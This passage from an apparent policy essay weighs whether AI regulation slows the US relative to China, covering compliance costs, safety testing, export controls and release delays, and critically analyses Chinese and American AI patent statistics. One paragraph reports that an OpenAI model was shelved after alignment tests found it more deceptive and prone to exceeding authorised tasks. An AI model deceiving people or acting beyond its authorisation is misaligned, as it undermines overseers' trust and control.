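To test how people behave in such games, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 participants into two-player races in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. A safe choice moved a player 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The results did not support the predictions that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 and that cautious people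 would play more safely. In an unplanned analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold back if they risked a shared catastrophe.

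## Whether regulation slows a country relative to its rivals

Premise 2 holds that regulating or pausing AI slows a country relative to its rival. Much of the evidence offered for it concerns only whether regulation slows the regulated country at all. Leaders of the Hoover Institution's Prosperity Program, for example, warn that overly restrictive American rules could drive talent and investment to rivals, and recall how nineteenth-century China fell behind after resisting railways and factories. They may be right about the United States, but its speed relative to China also depends on how fast China can develop AI under its own rules.

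A country that works at a fraction *s* of full speed for *t* months loses (1 − *s*) × *t* months of its lead only if its rival works at full speed. If rules and other limits hold the rival to a fraction *r* of the same full speed, the lead changes by (*s* − *r*) × *t* months. If American rules slow American work by 5 percent and Chinese rules don't slow Chinese work, the American lead shrinks by 0.6 months a year. If rules slow both countries by 5 percent, the lead stays the same. If Chinese rules slow Chinese work by 10 percent, the American lead grows by 0.6 months a year, even though American progress has slowed.

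A new American rule that slows the country's AI development by 1 percent makes its lead about four days shorter each year than it would otherwise have been, even if China's rules are heavier. China's own rules affect whether it can overtake the United States, but whether the American rule is worth having depends on what benefits it brings in return for those four days.

Whether a rule slows a country relative to its rivals also depends on whom it binds. A rule for everyone who develops AI in a country mainly slows that country, but a rule for everyone who sells AI there slows foreign companies as well as domestic ones.

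### The cost of complying

One of the best measurements of how regulation affects invention comes from French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, establish a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of innovating companies drops sharply just below 50 employees, as if companies were avoiding the growth that an invention might bring. Companies of that size might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the economists also tested how companies respond to growing demand in their export markets. Companies usually patent more when that demand grows, but the increase was much smaller among those just below the threshold.

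From these patterns, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. That reduction would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. If AI rules slowed American AI by the same 5.7 percent and nothing slowed China, the American lead would shrink by about three weeks a year.

The French figure is probably too high for frontier AI. The loss was limited to incremental patents, because a company that expects to cross the size threshold has reason to try for something big enough to justify the new obligations. The leading AI companies are also far too large to gain anything by staying small. But French labour law imposes obligations based on company size, while AI rules apply to particular activities such as training or releasing a model, so the figure is only a rough guide.

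The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, did much more damage to mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2 percent. Many of the missing apps would have found users, since the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly as much. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

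But we can't tell from these numbers whether Europe fell behind. GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based, so American and Chinese developers had to comply too. Janßen and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult to find apps the law didn't affect. Their study is good evidence that a rule can slow an industry, but it provides little evidence about whether a rule slows one country relative to its rivals. App developers are also often tiny, and a lawyer's bill can easily exceed what an app earns. Legal fees would matter far less to a company that spends billions of dollars on training a model.

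### What safety testing costs a frontier company

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten has tried to estimate what safety rules cost AI companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results. Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do its own testing, and compares this with a guess of $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6. Testing would then add at most 0.1 percent to the cost of training. People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 percent.

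Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of 12 to 24 months. We can use this to convert these percentages into time, since a *k*-fold advantage would give a lead of log<sub>10</sub>(*k*) times 12 to 24 months.

| Added cost of training | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 4 to 8 hours |
| 1 percent | 2 to 3 days |
| 2 percent | 3 to 6 days |
| 10 percent | 15 to 30 days |

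A constant surcharge causes this delay only once, because the country then stays the same amount of time behind where it would have been. So even if Alexander's estimate is ten times too low, the delay would be at most a month, though that is worth worrying about if the country's lead is only six months.

The estimate depends on the cost of training. If a training run cost $2.5 billion, the same tests would add 1 percent, excluding staff and delay. The estimate depends even more on whether testing holds up other work. If a company can't use a model internally until a month of tests is over, it may lose most of that month, even if the tests are cheap. This delay matters more as companies rely on their best models to build the next ones.

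The rules are also expanding. Alexander expected safety advocates to ask next for outside audits and location checks on chips, which he thought might cost another 1 percent. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which requires third-party audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). OpenAI endorsed it. The law that Amodei outlined in November goes much further, because it includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which is meant to slow development. The cost of testing can't be used to estimate how large that slowdown would be.

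Chip policy affects the lead far more than these safety laws do. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the US would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling advanced American chips directly to China could reduce the advantage to about twofold. By the same rough conversion, going from tenfold to twofold would shorten the US lead by 8 to 17 months. Alexander notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety regulation, including Sacks, have supported selling the chips.

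### Delay before release

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments and content reviews before release. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that argues against deregulation, uses Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot as its main example. Baidu held the chatbot back for about six months while regulators finished assessing it. Despite these rules, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a House hearing on competition with China that he suspected China had "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*.

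Abiri also writes that most leading Chinese models won approval within weeks once the paperwork was standardised, and that 346 services had registered by March 2025. The few weeks are a better guide to the present than the earlier figure of six months, which suggests that Chinese rules are no longer a serious burden. The rules also govern services offered to the public, so a Chinese company can train its next model while it waits for approval.

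In June 2026 the American government imposed a delay of its own. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its more powerful Mythos 5, on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. According to The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, the White House worried that people could get around the safeguards and use the models to find software vulnerabilities.

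The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI also initially limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners.

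The suspension lasted 19 days, and many people expected China to benefit. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) described developers and businesses around the world reconsidering their dependence on American technology. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, thought the suspension might give a big boost to open models, including those of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

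If so, the boost doesn't show up in American business spending. Anthropic's share among businesses rose 1.1 percentage points to 43.5 percent in July, the largest gain of any AI company, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Ramp's lead economist wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on Anthropic or OpenAI. Foreign customers had more reason to leave, and these figures could easily miss them.

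A company can also lose customers without losing capability. The order stopped people from using two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training others, though it did deprive Anthropic's foreign researchers of the company's best tools. Even if all research there had stopped, one of several leading American companies would have lost 19 days. The order also kept the models from Chinese companies, which may learn from American ones.

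OpenAI delayed a model without a government order. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. If it counts as the replacement, customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer.

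That is much longer than the few days that Alexander's percentages imply, because this time the tests found a problem. Testing takes little time, but acting on a bad result may take much more. A law that requires only testing and disclosure should therefore cause little delay, while a law that forbids the release of models that fail could cause weeks of delay whenever one does. Some of those weeks might be lost even without the law, since a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is less useful for building the next one.

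### Uncertainty and relocation

Companies may also slow down because they don't know what the rules will be. The Commerce Department had never extended export controls to AI models and access to them in this way, and Mayer Brown warned in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that this raised uncertainty for the AI and cloud-computing industries. A published rule with a known deadline would at least have let Anthropic plan.

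*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, examines share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Companies with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster AI hiring earned higher returns on the announcement. The paper attributes this to investors valuing experience with EU regulation. This is evidence of a relative advantage, but among companies rather than countries, and it reflects what investors expected from a draft law.

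If rules become burdensome enough, companies might leave. Abiri cites a survey in which 43 percent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders who say this may not follow through, and the effect on national rivalry depends on where they go. China gains nothing directly when a company moves from California to Texas or from London to San Francisco. An American frontier company could hardly move to China without losing access to the chips it needs. Individual researchers can move more easily, though American visa policy itself slows research.

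The most direct test of relative slowing uses patents. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared EU and American applications to the European Patent Office before and after several EU measures. The growth in applications was:

| Measure and technology | Applications counted | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, privacy technology | All | 22.6% | 47.4% |
| GDPR, privacy technology | "High quality" | 70.9% | 44.2% |
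| AI Act, core AI | All | 97.9% | 78.6% |
| AI Act, core AI | "High quality" | 126.7% | 104.9% |

Tomić and Dragičević conclude that EU regulation has not suppressed innovation, but their evidence on AI is too early to support that. Their data from after the AI Act was proposed cover only 2021, when it was still a proposal, and its first obligations began in February 2025. They also compared the EU with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path before the proposal. The EU did slightly better afterwards, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.58).

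The GDPR results are more useful, because there are several years of data and the EU didn't subsidise privacy technology at the same time. But the answer depends on which patents one counts. A patent is "high quality" here if it has applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, which may reflect how international a project is more than how good it is.

Tomić and Dragičević also estimate that regulation explains only 1.7 percent of the gap between EU and American spending on research and development, with a margin of error that includes zero. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding each explain far more. However, the study measures regulation with a general index of product-market rules, which is a poor measure of rules about data or AI. The differences in finance are large. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*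 puts annual venture capital investment at 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the US. Europe's rules don't explain its whole technology gap, but these figures can't rule out that the rules contribute to it.

### Rules that save time

Regulation can speed up an industry too. Abiri's best example is the regulatory sandbox of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which lets companies try out new financial products under supervision. It cut the average authorisation time by 40 percent, and participants raised 15 percent more money. But British finance companies already needed authorisation before the sandbox existed, so the example shows that good regulation can be faster than bad regulation, but doesn't show that regulation is faster than none.

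Abiri also appeals to the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed environmental rules prompt enough innovation to more than pay for themselves. Tomić and Dragičević, who are sympathetic to regulation, report some evidence that such rules prompt innovation, but say it is still contested whether they bring a net competitive gain.

Preventing accidents is a stronger reason to expect some AI rules to save time. At the House hearing, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network blamed regulatory overcorrection for America's lack of ready access to nuclear energy, and Anthropic's Jack Clark expected "really extreme overregulation" if an AI accident happened before there was a federal framework. Suppose an accident would lead the government to shut down frontier development for six months. A rule that delayed development by three days would still save time on average if it made such an accident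 2 percentage points less likely. Nobody knows whether a given rule would do that, but the required reduction is small.

Some safety rules may also slow the rival. Alexander points out that SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Chip-location checks would help the government catch smugglers. If better security prevented China from stealing even one frontier model, the US could easily gain more time than it had spent on testing. Companies might buy that security without a law, in which case less of the gain would be due to the law.

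Rules could also increase demand by making customers more confident in AI, which would give companies more revenue to spend on training. This is plausible for customers such as hospitals and banks, but none of these studies measures the effect on frontier companies.

### European, Chinese and American rules

The three sets of rules are difficult to rank, because they apply at different stages.

| | Main rules | Where the delay is likely |
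|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act: bans on some practices, duties for general-purpose models, stricter duties for high-risk uses | Documentation and testing of models, then deployment in areas such as hiring or medicine |
| China | 2023 measures on generative AI: security assessments and content reviews | Release to the Chinese public |
| US | State laws on safety policies, testing and incident reports, plus federal intervention in particular releases | Usually little, but sudden when the government intervenes |

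The EU has the broadest rules of the three, and it has postponed some of the heaviest. According to Jarroba's *AI Regulation*, duties for high-risk uses such as employment and critical infrastructure have moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI safety components in products such as medical devices and cars have moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Fudan University's account of the amendments says the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The postponement therefore helps companies that use AI much more than companies that build frontier models.

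Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey which found that a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 percent had not. Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation, opposes delaying the Act. It thinks a regulated digital market, combined with capital-market reforms, would reduce Europe's dependence on American companies. Even if Funcas is right, the benefit would take years to appear.

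The EU's AI Act matters less to the rivalry between the US and China than its size suggests, because it covers companies from both countries that offer their models in the EU. It would affect the lead mainly if one country's companies sold much more in Europe than the other's, or found the requirements much easier to meet.

China's rules require chatbots to satisfy censors as well as users, a burden American companies don't have. Abiri relays a warning from analysts in China that the 2023 measures might slow Chinese companies more than Western ones. But American export controls slow China more at the frontier than its own regulations do, because a shortage of chips is a much bigger obstacle than having to filter a model's answers.

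Written AI rules in the United States are light. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to have a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). A federal executive order of June 2, 2026 asked for voluntary cooperation, but ten days later the government took two models off the market, citing national security. This was the harshest restriction an American frontier company faced that summer, and it came from an administration that opposed strict regulation.

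Heavy rules could hurt the US most at the application layer, where businesses and armies put models to use. Alexander expects China to compete there, because it is strong in manufacturing and can tolerate somewhat weaker models. He is much more worried by Colorado's 2024 AI law than by SB 53, because the Colorado law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess their systems for discrimination every year. Thousands of small users can't comply with such requirements as easily as OpenAI can. Someone who fears China's factories and drones should therefore worry more about rules on the use of AI than about rules on frontier training.

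### When regulating a race helps

A rule that slows every developer down can still make them all better off if it stops them from taking risks that none would take without competition. *To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020) models when this happens. Developers choose between safe and unsafe work. Safe work costs more and moves a developer one step forward, while unsafe work moves it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a prize, and developers who finish together share it. An unsafe developer has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whoever does best.

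When the prize is large and the finish is near, the everyday costs and profits hardly matter. Two safe developers then do better than two unsafe ones if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But unsafe work is also a way to beat a safe competitor to the whole prize. A developer who thinks its competitor is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will choose safety only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is 50 percent faster (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, a rule that enforces safety does harm, because the delay outweighs the disasters it prevents. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers work unsafely even though all would be better off working safely, so a rule helps. Above 78 percent, they tend to choose safety without a rule. Han and colleagues also find that when the finish is far away, developers can be too careful, and society would gain from encouraging more risk.

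The case for regulation becomes much stronger if safety measures barely slow developers. Suppose skipping them makes a developer only 1 percent faster, in line with the higher of Alexander's estimates. Racing developers would then neglect safety at almost any risk up to about 67 percent, although a rule requiring the measures would benefit them whenever the risk was above about 1 percent. This assumes that a small advantage in speed is enough to win the whole prize, which is doubtful for AI.

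The rule in this calculation also has to bind every competitor, because a safe developer bound alone always finishes second to an unsafe rival. An American law would bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it could relieve the pressure they put on each other, but it wouldn't bind DeepSeek's work in China. Whether the US would be safer on balance depends on how much of the danger comes from competition among American companies and how much of their lead over Chinese companies they would lose under the law.

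## What AI patent counts in China and the United States measure

People often cite patents to support premise 3, that the rival is close enough to overtake, because recent counts put China far ahead of the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), reports that 131,121 AI patents were granted worldwide in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010. China accounted for 74.2 percent of the 2024 total and the United States for 12.1 percent, down from a peak of 42.8 percent in 2015.

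Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, also find China ahead, but with much larger numbers. They count 183,302 AI patents in China and 48,197 in the US in 2023. Stanford HAI's 2024 world total, which was 8.2 percent higher than the year before, implies about 121,000 for 2023. That is about 62,000 fewer than Fang and colleagues count in China alone.

### From application to grant

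A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years. To get one, an inventor or employer files an application that describes the invention and lists what the applicant claims to have invented. The patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months. An examiner searches earlier patents and publications to check that the invention is new and not obvious, and applicants often narrow their claims in response. The office then grants or refuses the patent, unless the applicant has already given up. This process often takes two years or more, so many patents granted in 2024 describe inventions made before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

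Researchers can count either patent applications or grants. Applications show earlier than grants what inventors are working on, but they include some that the patent office will refuse. Published application figures can also be years old. For example, the Our World in Data (2026) series on AI patent applications ends in 2021, even after an update in April 2026.

A patent applies only where it has been granted, so a company that wants protection in three countries generally needs three patents. The filings for the same invention are called a patent family. Counting families avoids counting one invention three times, but researchers then have to decide which country to credit for each family.

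Suppose engineers in Beijing invent something for Samsung, a South Korean company. Samsung files first in South Korea, but the American office grants the first patent and the Chinese office grants another later. Our World in Data would credit South Korea, where Samsung filed first. Stanford HAI would credit the US, because its office granted the first patent. Fang and colleagues count individual patents instead of patent families, so they would add one to the American total and one to the Chinese total. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents from 2010 to 2023 that uses Stanford HAI's data, would credit South Korea, because the applicant is based there. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Science and Engineering Indicators* (2026) would credit China, where the inventors live.

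### How software decides what counts as AI

Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official AI category, so researchers use software to find AI patents. One common method combines keywords with the technical codes that patent offices attach to each patent. Stanford HAI translates titles and abstracts into English, searches them for AI terms, and adds patents with codes it considers relevant to AI. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* describes a similar method.

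The US patent office uses machine learning to identify AI patents. Its researchers divided AI into eight fields: machine learning, natural language processing, speech, vision, knowledge processing, planning and control, AI hardware, and evolutionary computation. For each field, they collected a "seed" set of patents that almost certainly belong to it and an "anti-seed" set whose citations and technical codes are far from it. They trained a neural network to tell the two sets apart, then used it to estimate the probability that each American patent belongs to the field. A patent counts as AI if its probability is at least 50 percent for any field.

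Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model on the same seeds and anti-seeds, and applied it to American patents and English versions of Chinese ones. They dropped evolutionary computation because it had too few examples. They report that 97.0 percent of the patents their model labels as AI really are AI patents (its precision), and that it finds 91.3 percent of the real AI patents (its recall). The patent office's original model had a precision of 40.5 percent and a recall of 37.5 percent.

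But these scores come from different tests. Fang and colleagues tested their model on seeds and anti-seeds kept out of its training, so nearly every patent in the test was either clearly about AI or clearly not. The patent office's low scores come from 368 patents outside both sets, where the borderline cases are. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, recall that even specialist patent examiners had a precision of only 34.8 percent on such patents.

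The patent office has since improved its model. On examples withheld from its training data, the 2023 update had a precision of 57 to 91 percent and a recall of 80 to 97 percent, depending on the field (again excluding evolutionary computation). These scores are much closer to those Fang and colleagues report for their own model.

Fang and colleagues' model may well still be better. Patents that only their model labels as AI cite undisputed AI patents more often than do patents that only the patent office's model labels as AI. They also share more vocabulary with undisputed AI patents in nearly every field. But Fang and colleagues did not test the 97 percent figure on borderline patents or on hand-labelled Chinese patents.

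Even on the easy test, small errors add up, because one wrong label in any of the seven fields puts a patent in the AI count. The share of non-AI patents that the model mislabelled ranged from zero in machine learning to 2.5 percent in vision, and the seven rates add up to about 5 percent. The samples are small, with only 14 mistakes in all. But if the mistakes fall on different patents, and the model makes them at the same rate among real Chinese patents, then roughly 38,000 of the 183,302 Chinese AI patents in 2023, or about a fifth, are not about AI.

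People who use the same definition of AI can also disagree about individual patents. Pairolero and colleagues compared the patent office's old and new models on documents published up to 2020. Of the documents that at least one model labelled as AI, 55 percent were labelled as AI by only one. Three people reviewed 300 documents that only the new model had labelled as AI. They agreed with the label 39 percent of the time overall, but one reviewer agreed 20 percent of the time and another 59 percent.

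### Why the counts differ

Fang and colleagues count 62,000 more AI patents in China than Stanford HAI counts worldwide. The patent office's low scores can't explain this gap, because Stanford HAI doesn't use the office's model. Nor can different rules about which country gets the credit, since a world total includes an invention whichever country is credited. Counting families makes Stanford HAI's total somewhat smaller, for example when the Chinese office grants a patent on an invention that another office patented years earlier, but this is unlikely to account for such a large gap. Removing the 38,000 possible mistakes from Fang and colleagues' Chinese figure would leave about 145,000, still more than Stanford HAI's world total.

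The main reason is probably that Fang and colleagues use a broader definition of AI. They classify as AI 20.5 percent of the patents China granted in 2023 and 21.2 percent of those the United States granted. Their largest field is planning and control, and one of their examples from it is a controller that decides how much power to send to a processor's cooling device. Natural language processing, the field closest to chatbots, is the smallest of the seven fields. Pairolero and colleagues acknowledge that the patent office's definition, which Fang and colleagues adopted, includes technologies older and more general than today's AI.

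The choice of definition, counting rule and period also changes how far ahead China appears to be.

| Source and counting rule | Period | China | US | Chinese patents per American patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, families by office of first grant | 2024 | 97,990 | 15,920 | 6.2 |
| Fang and colleagues, patents by granting office | 2023 | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| *Owning the Intelligence*, patents by applicant's country | 2010–2023 | 220,463 | 80,371 | 2.7 |
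| Fang and colleagues, patents by granting office | 2010–2023 | 651,629 | 659,504 | 1.0 |

A politician could cite careful research to say either that China has six times as many AI patents as the United States or that the two countries are level. Fang and colleagues find that China has granted more AI patents per year than the United States only since 2020, and the earlier American lead roughly offsets this in the totals. Their American total also includes many patents that belong to foreign companies. Five of the ten largest holders are Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba.

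China's lead in AI patents in 2023 also appears to come mostly from granting more patents of all kinds. Its patent office granted 3.9 times as many patents overall as the American one (895,488 against 227,499), and 3.8 times as many AI patents by Fang and colleagues' count.

*Owning the Intelligence* finds that Americans specialise in AI much more than the Chinese do. AI makes up 9 percent of American applicants' patents and 2 percent of Chinese applicants'. But the paper counts 14.7 million Chinese patents in all, nearly three times as many as the 5.4 million Fang and colleagues start with for the same years. The larger number probably includes utility models, a lesser kind of Chinese patent that is easier to get.

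China and the United States patent similar kinds of AI inventions. *Owning the Intelligence* measures the overlap by comparing the share of each country's AI patents in each technical category and adding up the smaller shares. The total is 0.78, on a scale from 0 (no categories in common) to 1 (identical shares). But a basic image classifier and an excellent one can fall into the same category, so this score can't show whether the two countries' inventions are equally advanced.

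### How often later patents cite them

A forward citation is a later patent's reference to an earlier one, and researchers often treat it as a sign of the earlier patent's influence. According to Stanford HAI, American patents receive 52 percent of the world's forward citations to AI patents and Chinese patents receive 30 percent. The gap is wider per patent, with an average of 14.3 citations for an American AI patent and 3.0 for a Chinese one, based on the totals in *Owning the Intelligence*.

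We have good reason to distrust this comparison. Chinese AI patents are newer on average, so they have had less time to collect citations. Inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country. American applicants must also by law disclose the relevant earlier patents they know of, so American patents have long lists of references, mostly to other American patents.

Counting only citations from third countries removes the effect of countries citing their own patents. Patents from Japan, South Korea and the EU cite American AI patents 144,751 times and Chinese ones 17,221 times. Per patent, they cite the American ones about 23 times as often. The age difference must explain part of this, and so must language, since an engineer in Munich can read an American patent more easily than a Chinese one. But a preference for domestic patents evidently doesn't explain the US lead.

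Stanford HAI estimates that 19 percent of American AI patents and 44 percent of Chinese ones remain uncited ten years after publication. To account for the difference in age between the two countries' patents, it calculates, for each period after publication, what share of the patents that are old enough and still uncited receive their first citation. For example, if 30 percent are first cited in the first year and 20 percent of the rest in the second, 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8) remain uncited after two years.

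This method assumes that recent Chinese patents will attract citations as older ones did. The real figure will be higher than 44 percent if the recent boom produced weaker patents, and lower if it produced better ones. *Owning the Intelligence*, with data up to 2023, puts the figures at about 15 and 37 percent. It also finds that Chinese patents gain first citations about as quickly as European and Japanese ones for two years, then fall behind. So other inventors notice many of China's AI patents quickly, but a large number seem to go unused.

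Citations are an imperfect measure of patent quality. Stanford HAI and *Owning the Intelligence* both refer to research that questions them, and *Owning the Intelligence* also notes that the usual measures of quality, such as citations, renewals and stock-market reactions, often give conflicting results.

### Refusals, foreign patents and subsidies

Another possible test of quality is the grant ratio, the share of applications that end in a patent. If one country's applicants file 100 applications and get 30 patents, while another's file 50 and also get 30, counting applications makes the first country look twice as inventive even though both received the same number of patents. A low grant ratio is therefore a reason to distrust a high application count.

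A low ratio of grants to applications is less informative about granted patents, because examiners have already rejected the weakest applications. Stanford HAI and Fang and colleagues count only grants, so their figures depend on how strict the examiners are but not on how many applications fail. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research finding that American and Chinese examination standards are broadly comparable, and they exclude China's lesser kinds of patent.

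Critics also object that Chinese applicants seek protection abroad for only a small share of their inventions. Foreign patents cost money in lawyers, translation and fees, so a company usually applies for them only if it expects the invention to be worth something in that market. Fang and colleagues' lists of the largest patent holders give this objection some indirect support. No Chinese company is among the top ten at the American office in any of the seven fields. At the Chinese office, Microsoft is in the top ten for knowledge processing, speech and natural language processing, and IBM and Google are also in the top ten for natural language processing.

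The American lists go back to 1976, which favours older companies. A company that sells only in China also has little reason to pay for an American patent, however good its invention. A lack of foreign patents is therefore better evidence of where Chinese companies expect to do business than of how good their engineers are.

A more serious objection is that Chinese subsidies and official targets reward organisations for getting patents whether or not anyone needs the inventions. Universities are the most likely to seek patents for these rewards, because they rarely sell products that a patent would protect. *Owning the Intelligence* reports that universities and other educational institutions make up less than 3 percent of the world's AI patent holders but own 18 percent of the patents. Six of the 20 largest holders are Chinese universities. In Europe, educational institutions own less than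 3 percent of AI patents.

Fang and colleagues try to answer this objection by looking at whose patents private Chinese companies cite. For each type of owner, they divide its share of those citations by its share of all patents, then scale the results to add up to 1.

| Type of owner | Score |
|---|---|
| Other private companies | 0.467 |
| State-owned companies | 0.321 |
| Universities and other research institutions | 0.212 |

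Fang and colleagues add the last two scores to get 0.533 and conclude that private companies are more likely to build on the state sector's inventions than on each other's. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of the paper by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, repeats this conclusion.

But adding the two scores is a mistake. The scores already adjust for how many patents each type of owner has, so a company that chose its citations at random would score one third for each of the three types, and two thirds for the state sector. The actual state-sector total, 0.533, is lower. Private Chinese companies cite universities' patents less than half as readily as other private companies' patents (0.212 against 0.467), while American companies cite research institutions' patents almost as readily as each other's (0.475 against 0.525). Chinese universities clearly produce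 some AI patents that companies find useful, but these figures support the critics more than Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

### What share prices show

Share prices provide better evidence that Chinese AI patents have value. Fang and colleagues estimate a patent's value from how the company's share price moves when the patent is granted, a method economists developed for American patents. If a $10 billion company's shares rise by 0.3 percent around the day of the grant while the market rises by 0.2 percent, the extra 0.1 percent is worth $10 million. Share prices also move for many other reasons, so the researchers estimate statistically how much of the extra movement is due to the patent.

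Fang and colleagues used existing estimates of the value of American patents and applied the same method to the patents of listed Chinese companies. In both countries, AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in all seven fields. The Chinese premium was largest in natural language processing, knowledge processing and vision. Fang and colleagues argue that investors would have little reason to care about AI patents if companies got them only to please officials.

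This is a reasonable argument against the view that Chinese AI patents are generally worthless, but investors who expect an AI patent to bring a company a grant or a tax break may bid up its shares even if the invention is useless. The method also gives higher values to larger companies' patents, because a 0.1 percent rise in share price is worth $10 million to a $10 billion company and only $1 million to a $1 billion one. Part of the premium may therefore reflect larger companies getting more of the AI patents.

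The premium is relative to other Chinese patents, so it doesn't show how Chinese AI patents compare with American ones. American patents have higher values overall, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the larger American stock market. An average can also be high because of a few valuable patents, even if a great many others are worthless.

Stanford SCCEI says that the premium extends to patents held by Chinese universities, which are among those critics suspect most, but universities have no share price from which to measure it. The premium may well cover some patents held by state-owned companies, since such companies can be listed on a stock exchange. For universities, we have only the citations, which are much less favourable.

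### Which country cites the other more

Stanford HAI writes that American filings frequently cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less often. Fang and colleagues find the opposite, that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American patents than Americans do on Chinese ones.

The two could both be right if Stanford HAI looked at the raw number of citations and Fang and colleagues allowed for how many patents there are to cite. China has so many AI patents that Americans might cite them often in total while rarely citing any particular one. Fang and colleagues do make such an allowance. Their measure of how readily Chinese patents cite American ones is

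(citations to American patents ÷ number of American patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents).

A value of 1 means that Chinese inventors cite American patents as readily as Chinese ones, and a value below 1 means that they cite Chinese patents more readily. The measure for American inventors is the same with the countries swapped.

But the raw numbers also support Fang and colleagues. *Owning the Intelligence*, which uses an earlier edition of Stanford HAI's own data, reports these citations between 2010 and 2023:

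| | To American AI patents | To Chinese AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| From American patents | 759,316 | 26,331 |
| From Chinese patents | 137,950 | 590,617 |

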